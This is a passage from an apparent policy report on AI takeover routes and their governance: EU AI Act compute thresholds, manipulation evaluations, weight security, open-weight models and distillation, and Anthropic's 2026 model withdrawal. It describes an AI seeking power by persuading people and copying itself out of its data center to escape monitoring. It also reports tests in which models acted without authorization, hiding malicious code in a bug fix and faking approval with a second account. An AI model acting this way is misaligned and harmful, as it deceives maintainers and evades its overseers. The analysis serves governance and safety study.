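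The computer work for the weapons route can need even less compute. Puri's protein study, which is ordinary biomedical research, would take the 16 H100s between 20 seconds and four minutes. This shows how little compute some biological work requires, though it doesn't measure what designing a weapon would take. Puri notes in passing that someone might design a deadly pathogen with minimal compute, but would still need a laboratory to make it.

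Military weapons are a partial exception because an army of machines needs a lot of hardware, which is why Puri expects limits on compute to help against drone swarms. But Puri's own figures suggest that the drones themselves could be scarcer than the compute. Recognizing objects with a vehicle's eight cameras for four hours takes between 10^16 and 10^17 FLOP, less than 1 percent of what an H100 could do in that time at its 16-bit peak. This estimate leaves out steering and planning, so real drones would need more.

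### Whether low compute needs set persuasion apart

Chip controls therefore have much the same weakness against all three routes. They can make it harder to train a dangerous model, but once one is trained, a small number of chips may be enough to talk to a million people, attack a handful of networks, or help design something harmful. The main exceptions are operations that need many more chips, such as building lasting relationships with an entire population or breaking into tens of thousands of networks.

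Persuasion differs from other takeover routes because little remains to be controlled once the computing is done. There is no order for materials to refuse and no software weakness to repair. Officials could shut down the data centers that run a popular chatbot, but the same chips also serve people asking for recipes or help with their work. Filtering the conversations would be difficult too, since Puri observes that a phone fraud script can sound much like an honest sales call. The chatbot's operator could act more selectively by changing or withdrawing the model while leaving the rest of the service running.

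## The European Union's training-compute threshold

A chatbot's operator can change or withdraw a manipulative model, but may have little commercial reason to do so. The European Union's AI Act gives some operators a legal reason. It treats a very large training run as a sign that a model could be dangerous, and requires the developers of such models to assess and reduce several risks, including manipulation. It does not limit how much compute anyone may use. The threshold covers the leading commercial models but misses smaller ones that persuade people almost as well.

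### How a model comes under the strictest rules

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those "with systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51* page lists two ways for a model to qualify. Tests and benchmarks may show that it has "high impact capabilities", or the Commission may decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. If training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes high-impact capabilities without requiring tests. That threshold is ten times the level at which the MIRI treaty would ban training.

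The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The criteria (some of which appear in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, a law firm's guide to the Act) include the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and how many people and businesses use it. The Commission could therefore designate a fairly small model that a great many people use.

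The European Commission's guidelines also set a lower threshold, treating a model as general-purpose only if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video.

Article 55, as excerpted in *GPAI Models*, requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

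The Commission can move the threshold as algorithms and chips improve. The MIRI draft treats cheaper training as a reason to lower its limits, but the EU may well raise its own. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a Code of Practice that explains how to comply. The experts who led its drafting had assumed that the systemic-risk rules would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years, many of them no longer among the most advanced. A higher threshold would make sense for dangers that only the most advanced models pose, but it would also exempt some models that are already persuasive.

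### What applies in December 2026

The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. Models already on the market by then have until 2027 to comply, as Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* reported.

Enforcement began a year later, on August 2, 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A separate law left the 10^25 threshold unchanged but postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as scoring exams or sorting job applications, until December 2027.

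Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter also describes an open letter urging EU leaders to enforce the law fully. The letter points out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check their claims about compute use and test results. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would check such claims on site.

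Hacking seems to worry officials more than persuasion at the moment. The EU's technology commissioner has cited an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, as the kind of incident likely to recur.

### Manipulation in the Code of Practice

The Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way. Signatories agree to examine four risks for every systemic-risk model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The European Commission's text defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behavior or beliefs by "targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". It highlights long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

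This definition fits an AI that tries to win over a country or a general. It less clearly fits an AI that befriends ambitious people years before they hold any power, as in the argument about human proxies. But the loss-of-control category includes deception and power-seeking, so it should cover an AI that did this for its own ends.

On paper, developers must handle the risk of manipulation in the same way as the risk of biological weapons. For each of the four risks, the developer writes scenarios of how harm could occur, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It must also define risk tiers, which are measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. Tiers are mandatory for these four risks, but developers may use other criteria for other risks if tiers don't suit them. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer must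 reduce it before going ahead and, where necessary, restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

However, the Code does not set a limit on how persuasive a model may be. Each developer sets its own tiers and justifies them to the AI Office. Manipulation is also awkward to report as an incident, because a gradual change in what people believe may never produce an event that triggers a reporting deadline. Developers have two days to report after learning of a model's part in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days for a death.

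### Which persuasive models it catches

The UK experiments on training compute give a rough idea of where the threshold falls. The table compares some of the models from those experiments with the threshold by compute alone, ignoring the Commission's power to designate them. Both figures for Llama 3.1 8B come from the second experiment, in which the researchers added the reward model.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Persuasive effect | Position under the AI Act |
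|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | 7 × 10^21 | 1.2pp | Below the line for general-purpose models |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 × 10^23 | 5.9pp | General-purpose only |
| Llama 3.1 8B with a reward model | 7 × 10^23 | 9.0pp | General-purpose only |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6 × 10^24 | 8.0pp | General-purpose only |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4 × 10^25 | 8.7pp | Presumed systemic risk |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 4 × 10^25 | 11.8pp | Presumed systemic risk |

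The threshold separates Llama 3.1 70B from Llama 3.1 405B, whose persuasive effects differed by only 0.7 percentage points. Across those experiments, the effect rose by about 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. GPT-4o took 3.8 times the threshold to train, so on this trend a model trained with exactly 10^25 FLOP would be about 1.59 × log₁₀(3.8) = 0.9 points less persuasive. Persuasive skill therefore changes little with compute near the threshold, so the threshold does little to filter for it.

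The threshold is probably a better filter for hacking, where a weak model is more of a handicap. It does little about specialized biology models such as AlphaFold, which was trained with only a thousandth of the compute that the guidelines require for a model to count as general-purpose.

Tuning by someone other than the original developer mostly escapes the rules as well. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that whoever modifies a model becomes its legal provider only if they use more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 8B, a third is about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The UK researchers used at most 3 × 10^18 FLOP to fine-tune that model on persuasive conversations, about 80,000 times less. Their fine-tuning barely worked, but a company could repeat it thousands of times with better data and still have no duties as the model's provider.

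The original developer has less freedom. Under the European Commission's Code, it must update its risk report when a model's capabilities change materially, for instance through post-training, new tools or more compute per answer. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a new risk assessment before releasing the changed model. A change like the one that made GPT-4o more persuasive could qualify as material. The threshold doesn't measure such changes, but once a model exceeds it, the rules also cover all later versions of that model.

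The AI Act relaxes some rules for free and open-source models, but not for those with systemic risk, as the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* noted. This leaves a gap for open-weight models trained with less compute than the threshold, such as gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Training it took an estimated 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the threshold.

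Another part of the law covers some of what the threshold misses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists harmful manipulation and deception among nine banned practices. That ban took effect in February 2025 and has no compute threshold, so it covers a tuned 8-billion-weight model as much as GPT-4o. But as *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) points out, it applies only to manipulation that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The eight-week campaign of hidden persuasion in the United States changed each person's opinion so little that a regulator would struggle to prove significant harm to anyone, even if the same campaign could swing a close vote.

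Enforcement of the ban is also divided. The AI Office handles systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most of the rest, which would include a small company running a tuned open-weight model. The European Commission says in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026) that this will work only if member states designate these authorities properly and give them enough resources. Someone must also notice the manipulation first, the difficulty that upstream controls were supposed to avoid.

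### The case against training thresholds

In 2024 the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued that compute is a poor proxy for risk. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarizes her argument that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that more compute does not always mean more risk, and that much depends on how people use a model after training. The UK persuasion experiments partly support her, since training compute hardly predicted how persuasive the released versions of models were.

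Ansari also describes four ways to build a highly capable model while staying under a threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand an existing model, or spend more compute on each answer. The last method needs no additional training, and Ansari finds that none of the EU, US and UK instruments counts it in determining which models are covered. In the EU, however, once a model is covered, the Code tells its developer to consider the compute available when the model runs.

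The philosopher Toby Ord argues that developers could use this kind of inference scaling to get the abilities of a larger model from one below the threshold, by shifting compute from training to use. On some mathematics and science tests, models that reason at length before answering have matched ordinary models trained with ten times as much compute. Ord also argues that a developer could have a model reason at length, train a successor to give the resulting answers immediately, and repeat the process, so that each model improved on the last without being any larger.

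In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested both arguments on public benchmark results. The paper came out of a fellowship with MIRI's Technical Governance Team but does not necessarily represent MIRI's position.

The results weaken the first argument. Scores rose and then leveled off as models wrote more tokens, and models trained with more compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 25 times as much inference compute. (The example token counts, 1.6 million and 111,300, differ by a factor of only 14.) If the 25-fold rate held, making up for a hundredfold cut would take about 630 times as much compute per answer, and the gains might level off long before that point.

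The second argument is stronger. The cost of running one set of benchmarks at a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 73 per year, though estimates vary widely, so generating synthetic training data has become much cheaper. Nobody outside the companies can see whether they are doing it. One of the AI Act's recitals partly addresses this by counting compute used for synthetic data and fine-tuning toward the 10^25 total. A developer therefore can't avoid the threshold simply by shifting compute from the main training run to data generation.

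None of these benchmarks measured persuasion. Most covered science, mathematics and other subjects whose answers are easy to check. The study also compared two open-weight models from OpenAI, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. The larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on a test built around customer-service conversations. The customer-service test is the closest of the set to persuasion, though it is only one comparison.

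The best evidence on inference scaling and persuasion comes from the UK experiment in which a reward model chose the best of 12 drafts. The extra inference compute raised Llama 3.1 8B's persuasive effect from 5.9 to 9.0 percentage points. By the overall trend, a developer would need about 90 times as much training compute to get the same improvement. Ruiloba Portilla does not analyze this technique of generating many answers and selecting among them, but says it deserves further study. The reward model was a tuned GPT-4o, so the experiment doesn't show that someone could get the same gain using only models below the threshold. Still, Ord's first argument looks stronger for persuasion than for mathematics.

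### Thresholds as a first filter

Researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, defend thresholds for the more limited purpose of picking out the few models that deserve closer examination. Compute suits this purpose because it is easy to measure and a developer knows roughly how much a model will need before training starts. A regulator can then rely on tests of what the selected models can do. According to Ansari, the institute's researchers accept that thresholds need to be combined with capability evaluations and monitoring after release. Ansari largely agrees, calling thresholds necessary but not sufficient.

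The EU's law largely follows this design. If takeover by persuasion needs an extraordinarily capable strategist, which doesn't exist yet, training one will almost certainly take more than 10^25 FLOP, so its developer will have to test it. The threshold works less well for chatbots that are merely good at changing minds. A first filter is safe only if the models it lets through are unlikely to be dangerous, and models just below the threshold are nearly as persuasive as those just above it. Puri's estimates of the hardware needed for propaganda and fraud raise the same doubt about much smaller models. The Commission's power to designate a model by its reach could fill part of the gap, but only for systems that attract enough users to be noticed.

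### Measuring manipulation

Once a model passes the threshold, its developer has to measure how manipulative it is. Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, have published one of the most detailed methods so far. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies covering public policy, investing and health, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the United States and India.

Participants first gave their opinion, for example on a policy or on how to divide money between a safe fund and a risky one, on a scale from 0 to 100. A third of them then read cards arguing for one side. The others talked to the model for at least five turns while it secretly argued for a side. For half of this group, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative techniques. For the rest, they gave it the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. Afterwards participants gave their opinion again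 and could act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment to support a cause.

The researchers measured efficacy and propensity separately. Efficacy is how often people changed their beliefs or behavior compared with those who read the cards. Propensity is how often the model used any of eight manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and invented urgency. Another AI model counted these techniques, but only in the policy conversations, where the researchers had checked its judgments against people's.

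The model's effect varied by subject. It was strongest on investing, where people who talked to the model were more likely than the card readers to strengthen their view, to reverse it and to stake their own bonus money. On policy, the model changed views and led more people to sign petitions, but made no significant difference to donations. It did worst on health, where the model without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen a view that people already leaned toward. The health cards looked like customer reviews and may have been unusually convincing.

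The model used manipulative techniques in 30.3 percent of its replies when the researchers asked for them and in 8.8 percent when they did not, but the two versions were equally persuasive on policy and on most other measures. Conversations that appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's minds, while those that disparaged a group of people were more likely to. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they made.

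These findings make it hard to set the risk tiers that the Code requires. Counting manipulative replies is easy, but a low count doesn't mean that a model has little influence. Measuring influence directly takes thousands of people, and results from one country may not apply to another. Of 24 comparisons between India and the two Western countries, 22 showed a significant difference. Developers can test hacking skill on computers they control as often as they like, but running a full manipulation trial after every round of post-training would be much slower. Even this study left out companionship and romance, where an AI might have the most influence.

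Another problem is that the efficacy measure counts anyone who changed their mind, including people persuaded by a good argument. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning. Binder expects that a very capable AI could gain power through true statements and attractive bargains. Such an AI might score high on efficacy without manipulating anyone in this sense. The Code's definition is broader because it includes persuasion as well as deception.

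### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The two companies have moved in opposite directions on persuasion. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomy. OpenAI rated GPT-4o a medium persuasion risk under it in August 2024. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the tracked categories and said it would deal with the risk through its rules for how models should behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

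Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, in September 2025. The company set a warning level for models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. Gemini 3 Pro's report under that framework includes results from the method that Akbulut and colleagues describe.

OpenAI's approach mainly addresses how people use a model after release. This could stop a known propagandist, but it doesn't set a level of persuasive skill at which the company would hold a model back. Google DeepMind's approach does. Both companies signed the Code in 2025, so OpenAI has also committed to defining manipulation tiers for its most advanced models in Europe, regardless of what its own framework tracks. Because each developer chooses its own tiers, the same persuasive effect could delay a release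 at one company and not at the other.

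## Weight security and openly released models

A developer can restrict or withdraw a manipulative model only while nobody else has the weights. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's monitoring or usage rules, and can train away its refusals. Weight security could help against persuasion, hacking and weapons by keeping dangerous models with people who can switch them off. But it doesn't stop a chatbot from influencing its users while its weights remain in the data center.

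### Five levels of security

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) proposed the scale that AI companies and their critics usually use to measure weight security. RAND developed it after interviewing about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. Weights attract thieves because a model costs far more to train than to run. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. RAND found that at least one model among the most capable of its time had already leaked irreversibly.

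The researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights. Some exploit outdated software, and one uses a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full control of a computer. Others involve bribery, extortion or an armed break-in. Each security level (SL) adds protections against a stronger class of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added protections |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks with no particular target | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
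| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, security reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Several people must approve sensitive access; software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers of security |
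| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network except when serving users, eight independent layers |

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* came out in May 2026.

Leading developers are well short of that. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an outside assessment from 2026, puts them at roughly SL3. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's own report, Anthropic designed its protections to stop criminals, activist hackers and corporate spies. They do not cover sophisticated insiders or states that attack through previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic said that no frontier developer currently meets that higher standard. Because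 SL3 is meant to cover insiders, Anthropic may be slightly below it.

Companies' plans have also become less ambitious. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a comparison from August 2025, Anthropic was then the only company that said it wanted to protect its weights from states. Google DeepMind planned at most SL4, and only for AI that could fully automate AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its safety policy, explaining that it would probably be difficult or impossible for it alone to make its models highly robust against misuse by states. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* adds that the company now thinks some of its old commitments make sense only if its competitors match them. However, the new policy recommends SL4 to the industry, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

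Anthropic expects protecting model weights to get harder. It is adding data centers run by different providers, some less secure than others, and AI is improving attackers' skills faster than defenders can respond. Stealing the weights also becomes a more attractive way to get an unrestricted model as companies vet their customers more strictly and make it harder to copy a model through its answers.

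### What a thief would gain

The case for weight security is strongest on the cyber route. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 has more filters that block dangerous requests, and Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to invited organizations. A thief who copied the weights would get the model's abilities with no filters.

AISI's tests in July 2026 gave some idea of how such a model might behave. The institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models with safeguards disabled and internet access switched on. In ten runs, a model attacked real targets. In the most serious case, the model hid malicious code in a genuine bug fix for a public software project, then used a second account to fake approval. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions.

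Stealing model weights would help less with biological weapons, because a thief would still need materials and a laboratory. Weight security would still keep the filters on biological questions in place for most people.

On the persuasion route, a thief could retrain a stolen model to make false arguments that it had refused to make. GPT-5.2, for example, refused almost every request to argue for a conspiracy theory in the experiment by Costello and colleagues. The thief would still have to find an audience, because stealing the weights would not give the thief access to OpenAI's users.

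An AI with its own aims might also try to copy itself out of the data center, because a copy elsewhere could escape monitoring and survive if the developer withdrew the original. But an AI that gains power by talking to people has good reason to stay, since its developer supplies the chips and millions of users come to it there. It would need a copy elsewhere mainly after people became suspicious. Weight security therefore matters late in the persuasion route, when it lets the developer withdraw the only copy.

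### Persuading without leaving the data center

RAND left the misuse of legitimate interfaces out of its study, and the protections it recommends do little against such misuse. One protection limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. At one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 12 days to copy a 1,000-gigabyte model, which gives the security team time to notice.

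Conversations take up far less space than the model itself. Seven replies of 300 tokens each come to about 8 kilobytes of text, so the model's side of a million such conversations would fill 8.4 gigabytes and pass through the same connection in under two and a half hours. A company running a popular chatbot would need a much looser limit anyway, because a billion such conversations a day would produce more than eight times as much data as the model itself. Some of RAND's experts considered speed limits extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would be ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate use.

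People can also gain unauthorized access to a model while its weights stay secure. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a software flaw to obtain a key to its models. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released to only a few organizations. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, nobody reached the weights, and the company cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Anthropic could do this because the model was still running on computers it controlled.

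### How far open-weight models trail

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, RAND sees no value in guarding individual copies. The remaining protection is that open-weight models are weaker than the best closed ones, but that gap is now measured in months.

On October 16, 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the best open-weight model at hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier. In May, Epoch AI had found that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January on its index of general capability.

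How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Developers may be tuning open-weight models to the public tests, which would make them look better than they are. However, in August 2026, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and GLM-5.3 could do many of the programming and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's models a commercial success.

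None of these comparisons measured persuasion. In the UK experiments, the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so open models may lag less in short political conversations than in hacking. Closed models may have pulled ahead since then, particularly in skills those conversations didn't test, such as long-term planning.

The best open-weight models take a lot of hardware to run. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 35 H100s. At half a byte each, they would need 18, plus extra memory for conversations. That is slightly more than the 16 H100s that the MIRI treaty would leave unmonitored. Renting 18 H100s at $3 per chip per hour would cost about $1,300 a day. Few hobbyists would pay that, but a political party or a criminal group could. Smaller models need much less hardware,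 and Puri found that they are improving quickly.

### Copying abilities without the weights

A company can acquire some of a model's abilities through distillation, without stealing anything from the servers that hold the model. It sends the model many prompts, records the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. RAND includes distillation among its 38 methods of attack because the new model can mimic the original.

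In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing this on a huge scale since late 2024. The agencies allege that the companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly used resellers to hide their identity, shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched automatically to another route when an American company blocked one.

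The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate research technique but call these campaigns malicious because they broke the American companies' terms of use and evaded regional restrictions. They say that distillation is the core of the development strategy of the companies behind the campaigns, and that it makes training a frontier model much faster and cheaper.

The advisory's timeline for DeepSeek can't be right as written. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 the following month. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind.

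The accusation against Moonshot matters more for weight security. According to the agencies, it used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download. If so, some of Claude Fable 5's capabilities became public even though Anthropic kept its own weights secure. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, includes one case of illicit distillation involving its most advanced models, which is consistent with part of the accusation.

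Anthropic tries to make its models' answers less useful for training other models. It shows users only a summary of the model's reasoning, and a smaller model rewrites many of the comments that Fable 5 makes between steps of a task. When Anthropic trained other models on the protected answers, those models improved less at programming and hacking than they would have otherwise, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic says these defenses are not yet highly robust.

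Such defenses are poorly suited to protecting persuasive ability. They hide how the model reached an answer, but the answer itself is what persuades, and the user has to see it. Anthropic also judges a distillation attack by whether it improves programming, hacking or biology, so an attack that copied only conversational skill would not count as successful. But the US agencies say Chinese companies copied conversational abilities too, with Alibaba copying customer-service dialogue and DeepSeek copying coaching and assistance.

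It is less clear that persuasiveness copies well. In the UK experiments, fine-tuning on successful conversations hardly made models more persuasive. A company with millions of conversations might do better, especially if it could tell which had changed someone's mind. But an outsider who collects answers from a chatbot doesn't learn how real users reacted to them.

Knowledge of how to build a good model can also leak or be stolen. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) found 44 ways to steal it. Unlike weights, an idea for better training can be shared in a brief conversation, so competitors could still catch up even if the weights were perfectly secure.

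### A Russian network with its own model

The best-documented influence operation to use an open-weight model is CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), a report by the security company Recorded Future, counts at least 300 websites that the network had set up by September 2025. Many posed as local newspapers in the United States, France or Germany. Recorded Future attributes the sites to John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, with support from Russian military intelligence, which reportedly helped pay for his AI servers.

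Dougan had complained that Western models were biased against Russian views, and he probably switched to a version of Meta's Llama 3 8B with its safeguards removed. The model rewrites articles from real news outlets to give them a pro-Russian slant. The restrictions on commercial chatbots seem to have inconvenienced him somewhat, and open weights gave him a way around them.

Generating the network's articles takes very little hardware. The network had previously published over 19,000 articles a month, according to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*. If each were 600 tokens long, an 8-billion-weight model would need about 2 × 10^17 operations to write them all. One H100 could do that in about ten minutes, not counting the time to process the originals.

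CopyCop found it much harder to reach readers. Of 35 websites aimed at Americans, only six had carried the network's own stories or been mentioned on social media. Recorded Future still rates CopyCop's impact as significant, because its fabricated stories regularly drew high engagement from real users and sometimes entered mainstream political debate. But people seem to have prepared most of those stories, often with faked videos or documents, and pro-Russian influencers spread them. The language model mainly supplied ordinary-looking articles that made the sites seem real.

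The model made mistakes even at this. Some articles contained its remarks about the rewriting task, and one included a statement that its knowledge ended in January 2023. Recorded Future suggests that removing a model's safeguards can make it worse at following instructions. A better model would make fewer such mistakes, but the operation would still need the influencers.

Other propagandists have used closed models. Brandt, in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, describes a Russia-linked group that used ChatGPT to create a fake research institute, with papers and a list of real experts who had never agreed to take part. Its posts reached few people. Anthropic's September report also covers influence operations run through Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic could cut these groups off from their models by closing their accounts, but Meta had no way to cut off CopyCop.

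CopyCop used its model to write articles, which is less demanding than holding conversations. Its poor reach is weak evidence of what an open-weight model could do in a popular companion app, where users come for someone to talk to.

### The case for open release

Much of the best evidence about AI persuasion exists because companies published their models' weights. Hackenburg and colleagues could separate the effects of model size and post-training only because they had the weights of ten models. Limits on open release would make it harder for independent researchers to check what companies claim about manipulation.

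Open weights can also help people defend their computers. An organization that hasn't been invited to use Mythos 5 could search its own software for weaknesses with GLM-5.3, without sending confidential code to another company. This matters more now that Anthropic plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days to spot attacks spread over many requests. Epoch AI's measurements suggest that GLM-5.3 is somewhat weaker than the best closed models, though the blogger who summarized Anthropic's report considers it as capable as Mythos 5. Even an older model can find flaws that nobody has fixed.

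Openness also offers some protection against persuasion. A company can secretly change its chatbot's instructions, as Velez and colleagues did in their field experiment. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can be sure it hasn't changed since outside researchers tested it. But most people will use an open-weight model through a company's app, and that company can give it hidden instructions just as easily.

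Despite these benefits, a developer who can publish weights at any time can't take them back once they are out. Tests before release can't rule out later harm, because other people can improve the model afterward. In the UK experiments, using a reward model made Llama 3.1 8B about 50% more persuasive without changing its weights.

How much the loss of recall matters depends on who is running the model. A manipulative open-weight model would exist as many separate copies, most with few users, and each operator could switch off their own. A copy with millions of users would need a large company behind it, which a government could order to stop. Recall fails when the operator wants to keep the model, as a propagandist would. An ambitious person who had come to rely on an AI's advice, the kind of recruit that *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes, would also want to keep it. For $1,300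 a day, that person could keep talking to a model as large as Kimi K3, whatever its developer decided.

Closed models reach a given level of skill months before open-weight ones do, and their developers can watch how people respond and withdraw a model if necessary. Developers of open-weight models could reduce this risk by waiting for those results before publishing a model of similar skill. This would require closed developers to measure manipulation and share what they found, and Chinese companies, which make the strongest open-weight models, to agree to wait.

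## Withdrawing a deployed model: Anthropic in June 2026 and GPT-4o

Keeping a model's weights private helps only if someone is prepared to switch the model off. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled its two newest models within about a day of a US government order prompted by fears of hacking. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, brought it back within days when users protested, and retired it six months later. Neither company was dealing with an AI that sought power, but the two cases show that a company can withdraw a model quickly and that user protests can delay the withdrawal. If a model is persuading people to help it, withdrawing it ends the conversations at once but doesn't undo their effects, and someone has to notice the problem in time.

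### Two models disabled overnight

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program.

Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12. The order barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that all customers had lost access.

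Anthropic's other models kept running, so Fable 5's users could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 or to a competitor. Neither of Anthropic's statements gives the number who did. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to consider open models they could own, or to avoid the newest models. US allies also lost a cybersecurity tool, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

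### The government's reasons and its legal tool

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's filters. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic tested other models and found that less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also found that every model it tested, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. If so, anything the order took away was available to hackers elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but anyone with access to the other models could check it.

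Officials put more emphasis on the company's behavior. A senior official accused Anthropic of being unwilling to address the government's concerns, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, a Reuters story, reports wider worry in Washington that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could misuse advanced models. None of these accounts mentions manipulation as a reason for the order.

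The department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to a single company that it now needs a license to export something. Applying export controls to AI models and to providing access to them is unprecedented, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

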